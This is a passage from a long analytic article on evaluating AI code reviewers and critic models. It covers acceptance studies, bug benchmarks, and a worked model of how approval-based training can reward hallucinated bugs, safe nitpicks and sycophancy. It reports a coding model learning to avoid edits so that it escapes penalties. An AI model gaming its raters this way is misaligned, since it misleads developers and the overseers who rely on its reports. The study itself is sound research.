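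| Someone has already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one rejected comment, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading results forever. The developer answered that the server determines whether there is another page, so the loop would stop. In another, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a new function, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and the omission was deliberate. A third developer rejected a proposal to replace a list of repetitive tests with a loop because the existing version was readable enough.

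Only the pagination warning was a false alarm. The request for error handling might well have been right for finished software. Lin and colleagues classed 58% of rejections as invalid suggestions, but this includes out-of-scope or redundant comments, which may have been correct. A comment can identify a real bug even if the author refuses to fix it in that pull request.

Most of CodeRabbit's false alarms came from misreading the code under review (43.4%) or misunderstanding how the wider system was designed to behave (43.0%). Missing information from other files explained only 10.3%. A reviewer can fix the first kind of mistake by reading more carefully, but that won't fix the second if the team never wrote the design down.

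Developers rejected functional and maintainability comments for different reasons. They rejected 35.1% of functional comments as invalid and 21.1% because they went against the author's practice or intentions. For maintainability comments, the figures were 25.1% and 31.6%. Developers can often disprove a claim about a bug, but whether to tidy code is usually a matter of judgment.

Over the two years of the study, the share of CodeRabbit's suggestions that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Invalid suggestions made up a falling share of rejections, while conflicts with the author's practice made up a growing share. CodeRabbit's ability to interpret code therefore seems to have improved faster than its ability to match each team's preferences.

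Developers responded similarly to other tools. In the 470 conversations about Copilot, Cursor and Codex, their most common objection was that the code was deliberate (112 cases), followed by the objection that the suggestion was wrong (67). They dismissed only 11 comments as worthless, including the one whose reply gave the paper its title, and postponed another 25 rather than refusing them. Sun and colleagues found 50 replies to AI comments that had led to no change, and in 64% of those replies the developer defended the existing code.

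These reasons all come from the developers who wrote the code, and developers can be wrong. In a talk with the same title as OpenAI's paper, Trębacz (2025) described several times when a Codex comment on her own code looked wrong, and she realized it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. A developer with less time would have rejected those comments, and a researcher reading the reply would have recorded a false alarm. Trębacz also said that even experienced engineers hired to judge comments had trouble judging them on code they hadn't written.

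A developer can also reject a reviewer's fix but act on the concern behind it. In one project, a test was meant to check that a program had thinned out a series of measurements. An AI reviewer suggested checking that the first and last times hadn't changed. A senior developer refused, first because thinning drops points, and then because rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The AI reviewer then suggested allowing a small tolerance, and the developer added a check of the time range. The reviewer's concern was sound, although its original fix would have broken the test. Someone counting only first replies would have recorded this exchange as a rejection.

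### The author's experience

New contributors act on AI comments more often than experienced contributors do. In the GitHub Actions data, contributors with at most 124 earlier commits to the project addressed 16.1% of specific AI comments, compared with 3.3% for those with more than 1,013. Among the features Sun and colleagues measured, experience was the best predictor of whether an AI comment would lead to a change.

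Experienced authors may accept fewer comments because they make fewer mistakes, so fewer of the comments on their code are correct. They also know the project well enough to recognise a bad suggestion, while a newcomer may follow it out of caution. For a critic model, a newcomer's acceptance should count as much as any other under the first explanation, but less under the second. The data don't show which explanation is right. Experienced authors may also have been more common in the projects with the weakest tools.

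The replies to Copilot, Cursor and Codex fit the idea that knowledge of the project matters. When core developers, the most active fifth in each project, replied to an unresolved comment, 29% of their replies said that the code was deliberate and 11% said that the comment was wrong. Among less active developers, the shares were 17% and 19%. Core developers closed 78.1% of the resolved Copilot conversations that were closed by the pull request's own author. But the researchers don't report how many comments each group received, so that share doesn't show that core developers accept comments more readily.

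Developers may also act on more comments when they asked for the review. With the most widely used of the four GitHub Actions, they addressed 12.8% of specific comments when someone had to request the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically, though only 86 comments came from requested reviews. People who ask for advice are presumably more willing to take it, or they may ask when they already suspect a problem.

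AI agents now write much of the code under review. At OpenAI, Codex's comments led to a change 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of the time on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that Codex is similarly effective at reviewing both. The lower rate could mean that Codex raises more false alarms on its own code, or that people care less about polishing code they didn't write.

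### Raising approval by commenting less

A company can raise its AI reviewer's approval rate without making it find more problems. During AutoCommenter's early use at Google, the share of positive reactions stayed at about 54%. Google asked 15 developers from other teams to judge about 370 of the comments that had received reactions, and they considered 60% useful. Both figures were well below Google's 80% target.

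The 15 raters noticed that the unpopular comments tended to come from certain guidelines. Some were out of date or too vague to act on. Others produced comments that were correct but of little value, such as a reminder about a missing full stop. Google blocked comments on 17 guidelines. Without those comments, the past share of positive reactions would have been 66% instead of 54%. Google then blocked five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries of the ones that came up most often, and the share reached 80%.

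Developers came to like AutoCommenter more mainly because it stopped commenting on unpopular subjects, which didn't require a better model. Vijayvergiya and colleagues say that recall wasn't their main concern. In an experiment with about half of Google's developers, AutoCommenter had no significant effect on how long reviews took, though coding became slightly faster.

OpenAI made a similar choice for Codex and explained the reasoning. A noisy reviewer is one that developers learn to ignore, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They want Codex to make comments that maximise

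$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment prevents, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the cost of a person's time to check the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a false one. By this rule, a comment can be certain to be correct and still not be worth making. If a missing full stop does no harm, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is close to zero and the author's time is wasted.

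The rule can also justify posting an uncertain report of a serious bug, because $C_{\text{saved}}$ can be very large. An acceptance rate, by contrast, counts preventing an outage and fixing a typo as one acceptance each, and it doesn't count a bug that the AI reviewer decided not to mention. A team that chooses comments by acceptance rate alone would drop any kind of comment that authors usually reject, even if one in ten prevents a disaster. Trębacz warned in the talk that relying on such measurements could favour what is easy to measure over what matters in the worst case.

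### What acceptance measures

The CodeRabbit figures show how validity and fit combine in a single rate. Treat each comment as passing through two filters. First, the author decides whether it is a valid point for this pull request, and then whether it suits the project and the author's own habits. Of functional comments, 64.9% passed the first filter, and 67.5% of those passed the second. Of maintainability comments, 74.9% passed the first and 57.8% of those passed the second. The shares that survived both, meaning that developers accepted or discussed them, were

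$$0.649 \times 0.675 \approx 43.8\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.749 \times 0.578 \approx 43.3\%.$$

CodeRabbit's final rates for functional and maintainability comments are almost identical, but functional comments were more often invalid and maintainability comments were more often unwelcome. Someone who saw only the final rates would conclude that CodeRabbit was equally good at both.

The third influence is how easy the problem is to fix. Replies reveal little about this, because few authors admit that they ignored a good comment to save effort. In `shipping_fee`, the author can fix the boundary error by typing one character. If the same error came from the way the whole shop stored its prices, the comment would be just as true and more important, but the author would be more likely to put off the fix. Renaming `p` takes only a click, but the author's decision depends on whether the team likes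 short names.

A higher acceptance rate can mean that an AI reviewer finds more real bugs, picks problems that are easier to fix, or has learned what a team likes to hear. Acceptance is still informative because developers reject many false claims, so a comment that an author checks and accepts is more likely to be true than one the author rejects. But the rate alone doesn't show which of these explains the increase, or whether the resulting edits fixed anything.

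## Tests against known bugs: do approved comments find and fix defects?

A developer may accept a false comment, or respond to a true one with an edit that leaves the bug in place. To detect either mistake, researchers need evidence about the code that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the comment. They can plant a bug before the review, trace a later failure back to the change that caused it, or run tests on the revised code.

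### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, and had 29 experienced developers review them. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Developers worked alone in the first condition, and in the second they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written that review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

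| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept an average of 89% of the issues it had raised, but they found no more of the planted issues than developers who worked alone. The reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few others. ChatGPT missed, for example, a bug in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

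The extra issues in the ChatGPT condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the other issues that ChatGPT found. The paper concludes that ChatGPT's review turned up more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Its high-severity issues are the planted ones, and only about 14 of those 48 were functional. The rest were maintainability problems such as duplicated code, because the researchers copied the usual mix of issue types from Mäntylä and Lassenius. The two raters also agreed only weakly, scoring 0.315 where 1 is perfect agreement.

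The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the researchers' regression, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost the same with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the 95% interval implied by the standard error runs from about half the odds to about double.

The clearest effect was on where developers looked. Reviews in all three conditions covered about the same number of lines, but developers who had seen the same AI review tended to comment on the same places. Of the 484 lines that unaided developers commented on, 263 drew no comment in either of the other conditions. This matters when two people review the same change. Two reviewers who each find half the bugs independently will together find 75% of them, but only 50% if an AI review leads both to the same half.

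A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) had a similar worry, that reviewers would assume the bot would have mentioned any other issue. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. But in an earlier experiment they cite, with 85 participants, seeing other reviewers' comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

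The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant. Developers with the complete review were hardly more confident than those who worked alone, even though their reviews contained about twice as many of the planted issues. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how many issues the review missed.

The planted issues can't show whether the developers were right to keep 89% of ChatGPT's points, because most of those points were about something else. A later experiment with planted faults, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), doesn't answer this question either, because it varied whether the code was labeled as AI-written, not whether the reviewer had an AI review.

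### Wrong programs that people approved

The 2024 programming experiment by Wen and colleagues provides more direct evidence that people approve wrong work. Training raised human approval of a model's programs without making the programs more correct. On problems where the model's programs were wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

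Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but not because they had become careless. They earned more for correct verdicts, spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied less on reading the code and more on their own simple tests.

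The training reward, which imitated such quick checks, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with the verdicts less, at 0.49. When the researchers rewarded the model for full correctness instead, its programs improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to how critics learn from preference judgments. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between chatbot replies. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness didn't improve. Evaluators had three minutes per question, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The experiment didn't include a critic model, but the same thing could happen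 to one, because a code critique is also a prose argument that a busy reader has to check.

Both models were small and are now old. By 2026, several groups were scoring AI reviewers with automated tests instead of relying on a hurried person for the final verdict. Someone still has to decide what to test, and one group based its tests on human review comments.

### Turning human comments into tests

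*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a set of review tasks built from comments on real pull requests. A language model wrote a test for each suitable comment. The test had to fail on the code the reviewer saw and pass on the version in which the author had addressed the comment.

For the comment about an order of exactly 50 euros in `shipping_fee`, the test could be a single line:

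```python
assert shipping_fee([20, 30]) == 0
```

The test fails on the original function and passes once the author fixes the comparison. The false comment about an empty order can't produce a valid test, because the original function already handles that case. This requirement therefore removes many hallucinated bugs. Renaming `p` doesn't change what the function does, so a test for that comment would have to search the source text for the new name.

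To score an AI reviewer, the researchers give its critique to a separate coding agent, which revises the code without seeing the tests, and then they run the tests. If the reviewer points out the boundary error clearly enough for the agent to fix it, the test passes, however the critique is worded. Earlier benchmarks often compared the wording of AI and human comments, so they could score a reviewer low for describing the same bug differently.

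The benchmark includes only 234 of the original 1,313 comments. The researchers first kept the 595 that raised a specific, checkable issue, then obtained working tests for 481 of those. Finally, they dropped every comment that their coding agent couldn't act on successfully even when given the human reviewer's own words.

Only 42 of c-CRAB's 234 tests (18%) run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the source text, so c-CRAB mostly measures whether the revised code looks the way a human reviewer wanted.

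| AI reviewer | Comments written | Behaviour tests passed | Source-text tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Claude Code wrote about four times as many comments as Codex and passed nearly twice the share of source-text tests, but each passed 16 of the 42 behaviour tests. With so few behaviour tests, a real difference could be missed. Still, most of Claude Code's lead in the overall score, 32.1% to 20.1%, comes from matching reviewers' requests about how the code should be written.

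A source-text test can also reject a sound comment. In one project, a human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for `TextField`, a field type with no such limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit and suggested raising or documenting it. The test searched for `TextField`, so Claude Code failed. The researchers defend this result because the human's fix removes the problem completely, while a higher limit only postpones it. That's reasonable here, but the test measures whether a comment agrees with the reviewer's solution as well as whether it detects the problem.

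AI reviewers can score low on c-CRAB even when their comments are useful. Two people examined 92 of the comments, from six pull requests, and considered 77 (84%) useful. The reviewers had mostly raised points that no human had, which c-CRAB doesn't credit. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so extra comments can't lower a reviewer's score unless they confuse the coding agent.

### The bugs that reviewers missed

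Benchmarks made from human comments leave out the bugs that every reviewer overlooked, which are the ones an AI reviewer would be most useful for catching. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark called CRBugBench. Half of its 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging, and the rest contain a bug discovered only after the merge. To find the bugs that reviewers had missed, the researchers traced later bug fixes back through each project's history to the change that introduced the faulty lines. They checked 40 tasks by hand and judged 37 valid.

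All ten models in the study did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed than on bugs they had caught. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included 79.6% of the caught bugs among its five most serious findings, but only 64.2% of the missed ones. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 59.1% and 36.4%. Bugs that human reviewers catch therefore seem to be easier for models too, so a benchmark that contains only those will overstate how many bugs an AI reviewer finds.

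Still, finding 64.2% of the bugs that people missed is a strong result, and far better than GPT-4's performance in the earlier experiment would suggest. But this measures only recall. The researchers didn't check whether the other comments in each review were true, so a team can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

On this benchmark, people were relatively better than AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems and relatively worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This fits the evidence that readability is easier to judge than behaviour. But the way the researchers collected bugs may exaggerate the difference. A missed bug enters the data only if somebody later reports and fixes it, which is more likely for a crash than for confusing code, so reviewers may have missed many maintainability problems that nobody reported.

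Expert lists of known issues are incomplete too. For CodeReviewBench, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues compared two rankings of 11 AI review tools, one based on whether developers acted on the tools' comments in live projects and the other on whether the tools found 136 issues that experts had listed for 50 pull requests. The rankings by precision agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, but the rankings by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, showed almost no correlation (−0.05).

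The precision result is good evidence that developers' approval carries information about the quality of comments, although 11 tools is a small sample and the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. The disagreement on F1 comes from recall. Developers fix the issues they care about, while experts try to list everything, so "missed" means something different in each ranking. Neither list is complete. At least three tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that the experts hadn't listed, and six of the issues the experts did list weren't found by any of 20 tools. An issue that both the reviewer and the developer overlook isn't counted as a miss. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

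### Scoring a reviewer by whether the revised code works

Another way to score a reviewer is to check whether its review led to working code, without judging the review's text. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes one such benchmark, SWE-Review (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One model writes code to resolve an issue, an AI reviewer criticises it, and the code is revised in a repeating loop. The reviewer's score is the share of issues resolved at the end.

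Such a score has to count harm as well as help. If a share $p$ of the first attempts pass the tests, and review repairs a share $r$ of the failures but breaks a share $b$ of the successes, the pass rate changes by

$$(1 - p)\,r - p\,b.$$

When most first attempts already pass, even a small $b$ can cancel out the repairs. An experiment in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with 500 programming issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Before review, 407 attempts passed the hidden tests. An AI review that followed prepared guidance repaired eight of the 93 failures ($r \approx 8.6\%$) and broke two of the 407 successes ($b \approx 0.5\%$), raising the number that passed to 413.

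That gain could easily be due to chance. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The reviewed attempts also had extra computing time, so the improvement may not have come from the review itself.

Among the 405 attempts that passed the benchmark's tests both before and after review, the review changed the code in 86. For selected cases, the researchers added a test that the original code failed and the revised code passed. In those cases, the review had fixed a real fault that the benchmark's tests couldn't detect.

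A smaller study shows how a weak code author can hide a reviewer's contribution. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic review each other's code for 12 old GitHub issues. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the hidden tests both before and after review, and 36 failed both times. But for nine of the issues the models received only the title, and no attempt at those issues passed. A reviewer can't be expected to fix code without a description of what it should do, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether AI review works.

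The score depends on both the reviewer and the reviser. The reviewer gets no credit for reporting a real bug if the reviser ignores it, but does get credit if the reviser happens to fix a bug that the critique never mentioned. Comparing the result with a run in which the reviser gets a second attempt but no critique would help separate their contributions.

### A resolved comment and a repaired bug

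Live projects usually have no hidden test, so researchers and companies often treat a resolved comment or an edited line as a sign of success. Alenezi argues that these events show only that work has proceeded. Whether a bug is fixed can change from one version of the code to the next.

His example is a function called `parse_quantity`, which should reject any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The table shows five versions of the function and compares its real state in each with two simple ways of deciding whether the comment is resolved. The first counts the comment as resolved once the commented line has changed, and never reopens it. The second runs each version on the reviewer's −3.

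| Version | What the author did | Line changed? | Rejects −3? | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | Submitted the original code | No | No | Bug present |
| r1 | Reformatted the line | Yes: "resolved" | No | Bug present |
| r2 | Rejected negative numbers but not zero | "Resolved" | Yes: "resolved" | Bug partly present |
| r3 | Moved the check to a helper function and rejected zero too | "Resolved" | "Resolved" | Repaired |
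| r4 | Changed the helper, which let zero through again | "Resolved" | "Resolved" | Bug back |

After the comment, the bug is present in r1, r2 and r4, and the changed-line rule is wrong about all three. The reviewer's example shows that r1 is still broken but misses the problem with zero in r2 and r4. Also testing 0 and an ordinary quantity such as 7 gives the right answer for every version. A team that ran all three checks at r3 and then stopped would still miss the bug's return in r4, which happened without any change to `parse_quantity` itself.

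Alenezi measured such errors by generating 441 artificial histories from 12 small Python programs and running a fuller set of checks on every version. The problem remained in 631 of the states he examined after the original comment. The changed-line rule marked 460 of these (72.9%) as resolved.

That figure depends heavily on which kinds of edit Alenezi chose to include in the histories, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in real projects. In 194 of the 631 states, the only edit was cosmetic, which always causes the rule to err. Without those states, the error rate would have been 266 out of 437, or 61%. It could be far lower in a project where developers rarely reformat a commented line without fixing the problem. The histories show how the rule goes wrong, but measuring how often this happens in practice would require a study of real pull requests.

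The rule also made the opposite error in 41 states, leaving the comment open even though the author had fixed the problem by adding code around the commented line. A resolution rate based on changed lines may therefore be too high or too low, and comparing two AI reviewers by this rate is fair only if the errors affect both equally.

Alenezi proposes attaching checks to each comment and rerunning them whenever the code they depend on changes. With three checks per comment, drawn from the full set, this method wrongly marked 11% of the still-faulty states as resolved and detected 80.4% of the cases in which a repaired problem returned. Most of the remaining errors came from checks that covered only part of the problem.

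Even good checks depend on how someone interprets the comment. Alenezi had an AI agent write a second full set of checks using only the original code and the comments. The two sets gave different results for 92 of 1,284 states (7%), mostly where the comment was ambiguous. In one case, a reviewer had asked for a "dotted domain" in an email address without saying whether it could end with a dot. The reviewer would have to clarify this, because running the code shows only what it currently accepts.

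## What a critic gains by pleasing its judges: a worked model

A critic model trained on approval can go wrong by reporting bugs that don't exist, or by sticking to safe, minor comments instead of reporting serious bugs it is unsure about. Simple arithmetic shows when either one would win it more approval.

### When a hallucinated bug raises the score

Suppose a critic model adds a hallucinated bug to its critique, such as the crash on an empty order in `shipping_fee`. A rater who believes the report raises the critique's score by $b$. A rater who sees through it lowers the score by $h$. If raters spot such reports with probability $d$, the expected change in the score is

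$$(1-d)\,b - d\,h.$$

Leaving the report out changes nothing, so including it pays whenever

$$d < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

With the invented values $b = h = 1$, the break-even point is 0.5. If raters spot only 30% of hallucinated bugs, each one adds $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points to the critique's score on average. Training makes high-scoring critiques more likely whatever the reason for their scores, so the critic can learn to hallucinate bugs without any intention to deceive.

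The value of $d$ depends on how often raters check a claim and how often checking exposes a false one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI reviews of research papers. One said an AI reviewer seemed correct that a paper's code lacked a check, but admitted to not having read all of the code. The claim may well have been right, but a rater who works this way would also approve some false claims.

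The closest measurements of $d$ come from experiments by Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators judged programs and answers rather than critiques. After the models' training, they spotted about 52% of the wrong programs and 30% of the wrong answers. If $b$ and $h$ were equal, the rate for programs would be just above the break-even point and the rate for answers well below it.

Training can lower $d$ even if raters stay equally careful. Suppose half of a critic's hallucinated bugs are obvious and raters spot 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and raters spot 30%. With $b = h = 1$, although hallucinated bugs lose 0.2 points on average, the obvious ones lose 0.8 and the subtle ones gain 0.4. Training therefore removes the obvious ones and keeps the subtle ones.

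Reactions at Atlassian suggest that developers often approve of false claims. *HalluJudge* compared 143 AI comments with the code and found that 32 (22%) contained something the code didn't support. It also used language models to judge the comments that developers had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The published rates for one version of this judge imply that developers gave a thumbs-up to about 62% of the comments it labeled hallucinated and 69% of the rest. For the version that best matched the human labels, the figures were about 65% and 67%. The judge's mistakes would hide some of any real difference.

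### What a reference bug does and doesn't fix

Now give the rater a description of the boundary error in `shipping_fee`, and suppose that catching it earns three points, another invented value.

| Critique | Boundary error | False crash report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Boundary error only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

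Finding the real bug is now by far the best way to score. But the crash report still adds 0.4 points, because a description of the boundary error doesn't cover empty orders. The description may help indirectly, since a rater who doesn't have to search for the main bug has more time to check everything else.

CriticGPT learned mostly from ratings made with a reference bug, yet McAleese and colleagues considered its rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks quite high.

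### Instructing raters to deduct more

A company can tell raters to punish false claims more heavily, which can work even when raters miss most of them. If $b = 1$ and $d = 0.3$, hallucinated bugs no longer raise the critic's expected score once $h$ exceeds about 2.3.

A harsher penalty also discourages honest reports that might be wrong. Suppose a report has probability $p$ of describing a real bug, and raters believe every true report. Its expected reward is

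$$p\,b + (1-p)\left[(1-d)\,b - d\,h\right].$$

The table keeps $b = 1$ and $d = 0.3$ and varies the penalty.

| Penalty $h$ | Hallucinated bug | Report with a 50% chance of being real | Reporting pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 33% |
| 9 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

A penalty of 4 discourages the critic from inventing bugs but not from reporting uncertain ones. If the penalty is 9, the critic also learns to leave out a possible bug that has an even chance of being real.

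Kalai, Nachum and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to tests of language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above $t$. When $t$ is 50%, the deduction is one point.

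That calculation assumes the grader knows the right answer, so $d = 1$. Raters who spot only 30% of false reports would have to deduct about 5.7 points to set the same threshold, partly to cancel the points they mistakenly award for the false reports they miss.

Another option is to have the critic state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for correct answers plus a score for how well their stated confidence matched the results. A critic trained this way could say that a possible bug has a 50% chance of being real, without bluffing. But this training requires knowing whether each bug was real, which a rater's approval can't establish.

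Models do learn to avoid penalties. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer partly on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A critic with a harsh penalty for false reports and none for missed bugs would have a similar incentive to report nothing.

### Why acceptance favours the safe comment

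True comments can also distort training, because some are much more valuable than others. In OpenAI's formula, from Trębacz and colleagues, the value of a comment is the expected saving minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. They don't publish figures for these amounts, so the table uses invented ones, in minutes of a developer's time.

| | Possible bug | Style comment |
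|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 50% | 95% |
| Time saved if correct | 60 | 2 |
| Time to check | 5 | 1 |
| Time lost if false | 10 | 10 |
| Value | $30 - 5 - 5 = 20$ | $1.9 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$ |

The bug report is worth 50 times as much as the style comment. It would be worth posting even with a 22% chance of being correct, while the style comment needs about a 92% chance.

If authors accept exactly the comments that are correct, though, they accept the style comment almost twice as often as the bug report. A critic that writes only style comments has a 95% acceptance rate. Adding one bug report for each style comment lowers the rate to 72.5%, although it raises the value from 0.4 minutes per style comment to 20.4 minutes per pair. Training on the acceptance rate would therefore push the critic to drop the bug reports.

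Penalising rejections doesn't solve this problem. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a reward for a model that suggests code as a developer types. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

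For a critic with the same reward, the bug report would earn an average of 0.25 points and the style comment 0.70. The critic would maximize its reward by writing both, or by writing only the style comment if it had room for just one. Reporting hallucinated bugs would also increase its reward on average unless developers rejected more than 75% of them. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on the size of a suggestion.

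### Severity, and comments nobody acts on

Weighting each acceptance by the time it saves would make the bug report score higher again, at 30 minutes to 1.9. But someone has to decide how severe each problem is, and if raters rely on the critique's own wording, the critic gains by exaggerating. Suppose an alarming report earns five points when a rater believes it and still loses only one when the rater doesn't. Hallucinating such bugs then raises the critic's expected score unless raters spot more than 83% of them.

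The severity estimate should therefore come from tests or from someone who knows the system. Another model's estimate may not be good enough. In Shen and colleagues' study of Claude 5.5 reviewers, Haiku, at one setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. It may have rated these defects as too minor to matter, but the researchers didn't determine why it accepted the patches.

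A stronger objection is that a comment nobody acts on has little practical value, even if it is true. OpenAI's formula can include this by multiplying the time saved by the chance that the author acts on a correct comment. If that chance is 20%, the bug report's value falls from 20 minutes to

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 60 - 5 - 5 = -4.$$

The report is worth posting only if the author would act on it more than a third of the time. Approval is therefore part of a comment's usefulness, though not all of it, and a critic that ignored approval completely would waste people's time.

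The right balance also differs between teams. Trębacz and colleagues let developers steer Codex with written instructions, and tested versions ranging from reporting only critical, certain problems to reporting as many as possible. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of respondents reported using people's feedback from reviews to improve their AI reviewer's instructions or background information. Approval can therefore shape an AI reviewer even without training. Complaining about nitpicks will probably give a team a more useful reviewer, but if the team complains about every false alarm, the reviewer may stop reporting bugs it is unsure about.

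### Random disagreement and shared bias

Preference judgments add another difficulty, because raters often disagree. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers critique A to critique B depends only on the difference between their scores. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the fitted difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. Now suppose that 30% of their choices are flipped at random, perhaps by careless clicks. They appear to choose A only

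$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of the time, and the difference shrinks to about 0.66. A still wins, but engineers need about 16 times as many comparisons to be equally sure of it.

Experiments show the same gradual weakening. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), flipping more labels at random pushed reward models' predictions towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The models scored 0.804 with 25% of the training labels corrupted at random, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532 with 100%. Random errors did more harm on difficult conversations and reasoning, which may be closer to judging a critique of code.

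A bias that raters share is worse, because it doesn't average out. Suppose critique A reports a real bug and deserves a score one point higher than critique B, but B sounds more confident and raters unknowingly give it 1.5 points for that. The chance that a rater prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-1.5)}} \approx 38\%.$$

After 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 28% to 47%. After 10,000, it runs from 37% to 39%. More data narrows the interval but leaves it below 50%, so the reward model still learns to rate the worse critique higher.

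If raters are equally generous to all critiques, the extra points cancel out in the difference. Shared biases are harmful when they favour a particular feature. Lambert lists several, including length, formatting, flattery and a strong opening, and considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied one such bias, the tendency to reward answers that agree with a user's false belief. They showed mathematically that a reward model can learn this bias even from unlimited data, and that training can then amplify it. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average than correction. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced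 it on the rest.

Their formula can also show how quickly hallucinated bugs might spread. It multiplies the odds of a type of answer by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is its advantage in reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose 20% of a critic's critiques contain a hallucinated bug that adds 0.4 points to the reward, and the critiques are otherwise equally good. The share with a hallucinated bug rises to 27% if $\beta = 1$ and to 65% if $\beta = 5$.

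Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers. Code authors are in a similar position when they rate critiques of their own code. An author who is sure that `>` is right in `shipping_fee` may prefer a critique that doesn't flag it. An independent rater is less attached to the code but may still share the misunderstanding.

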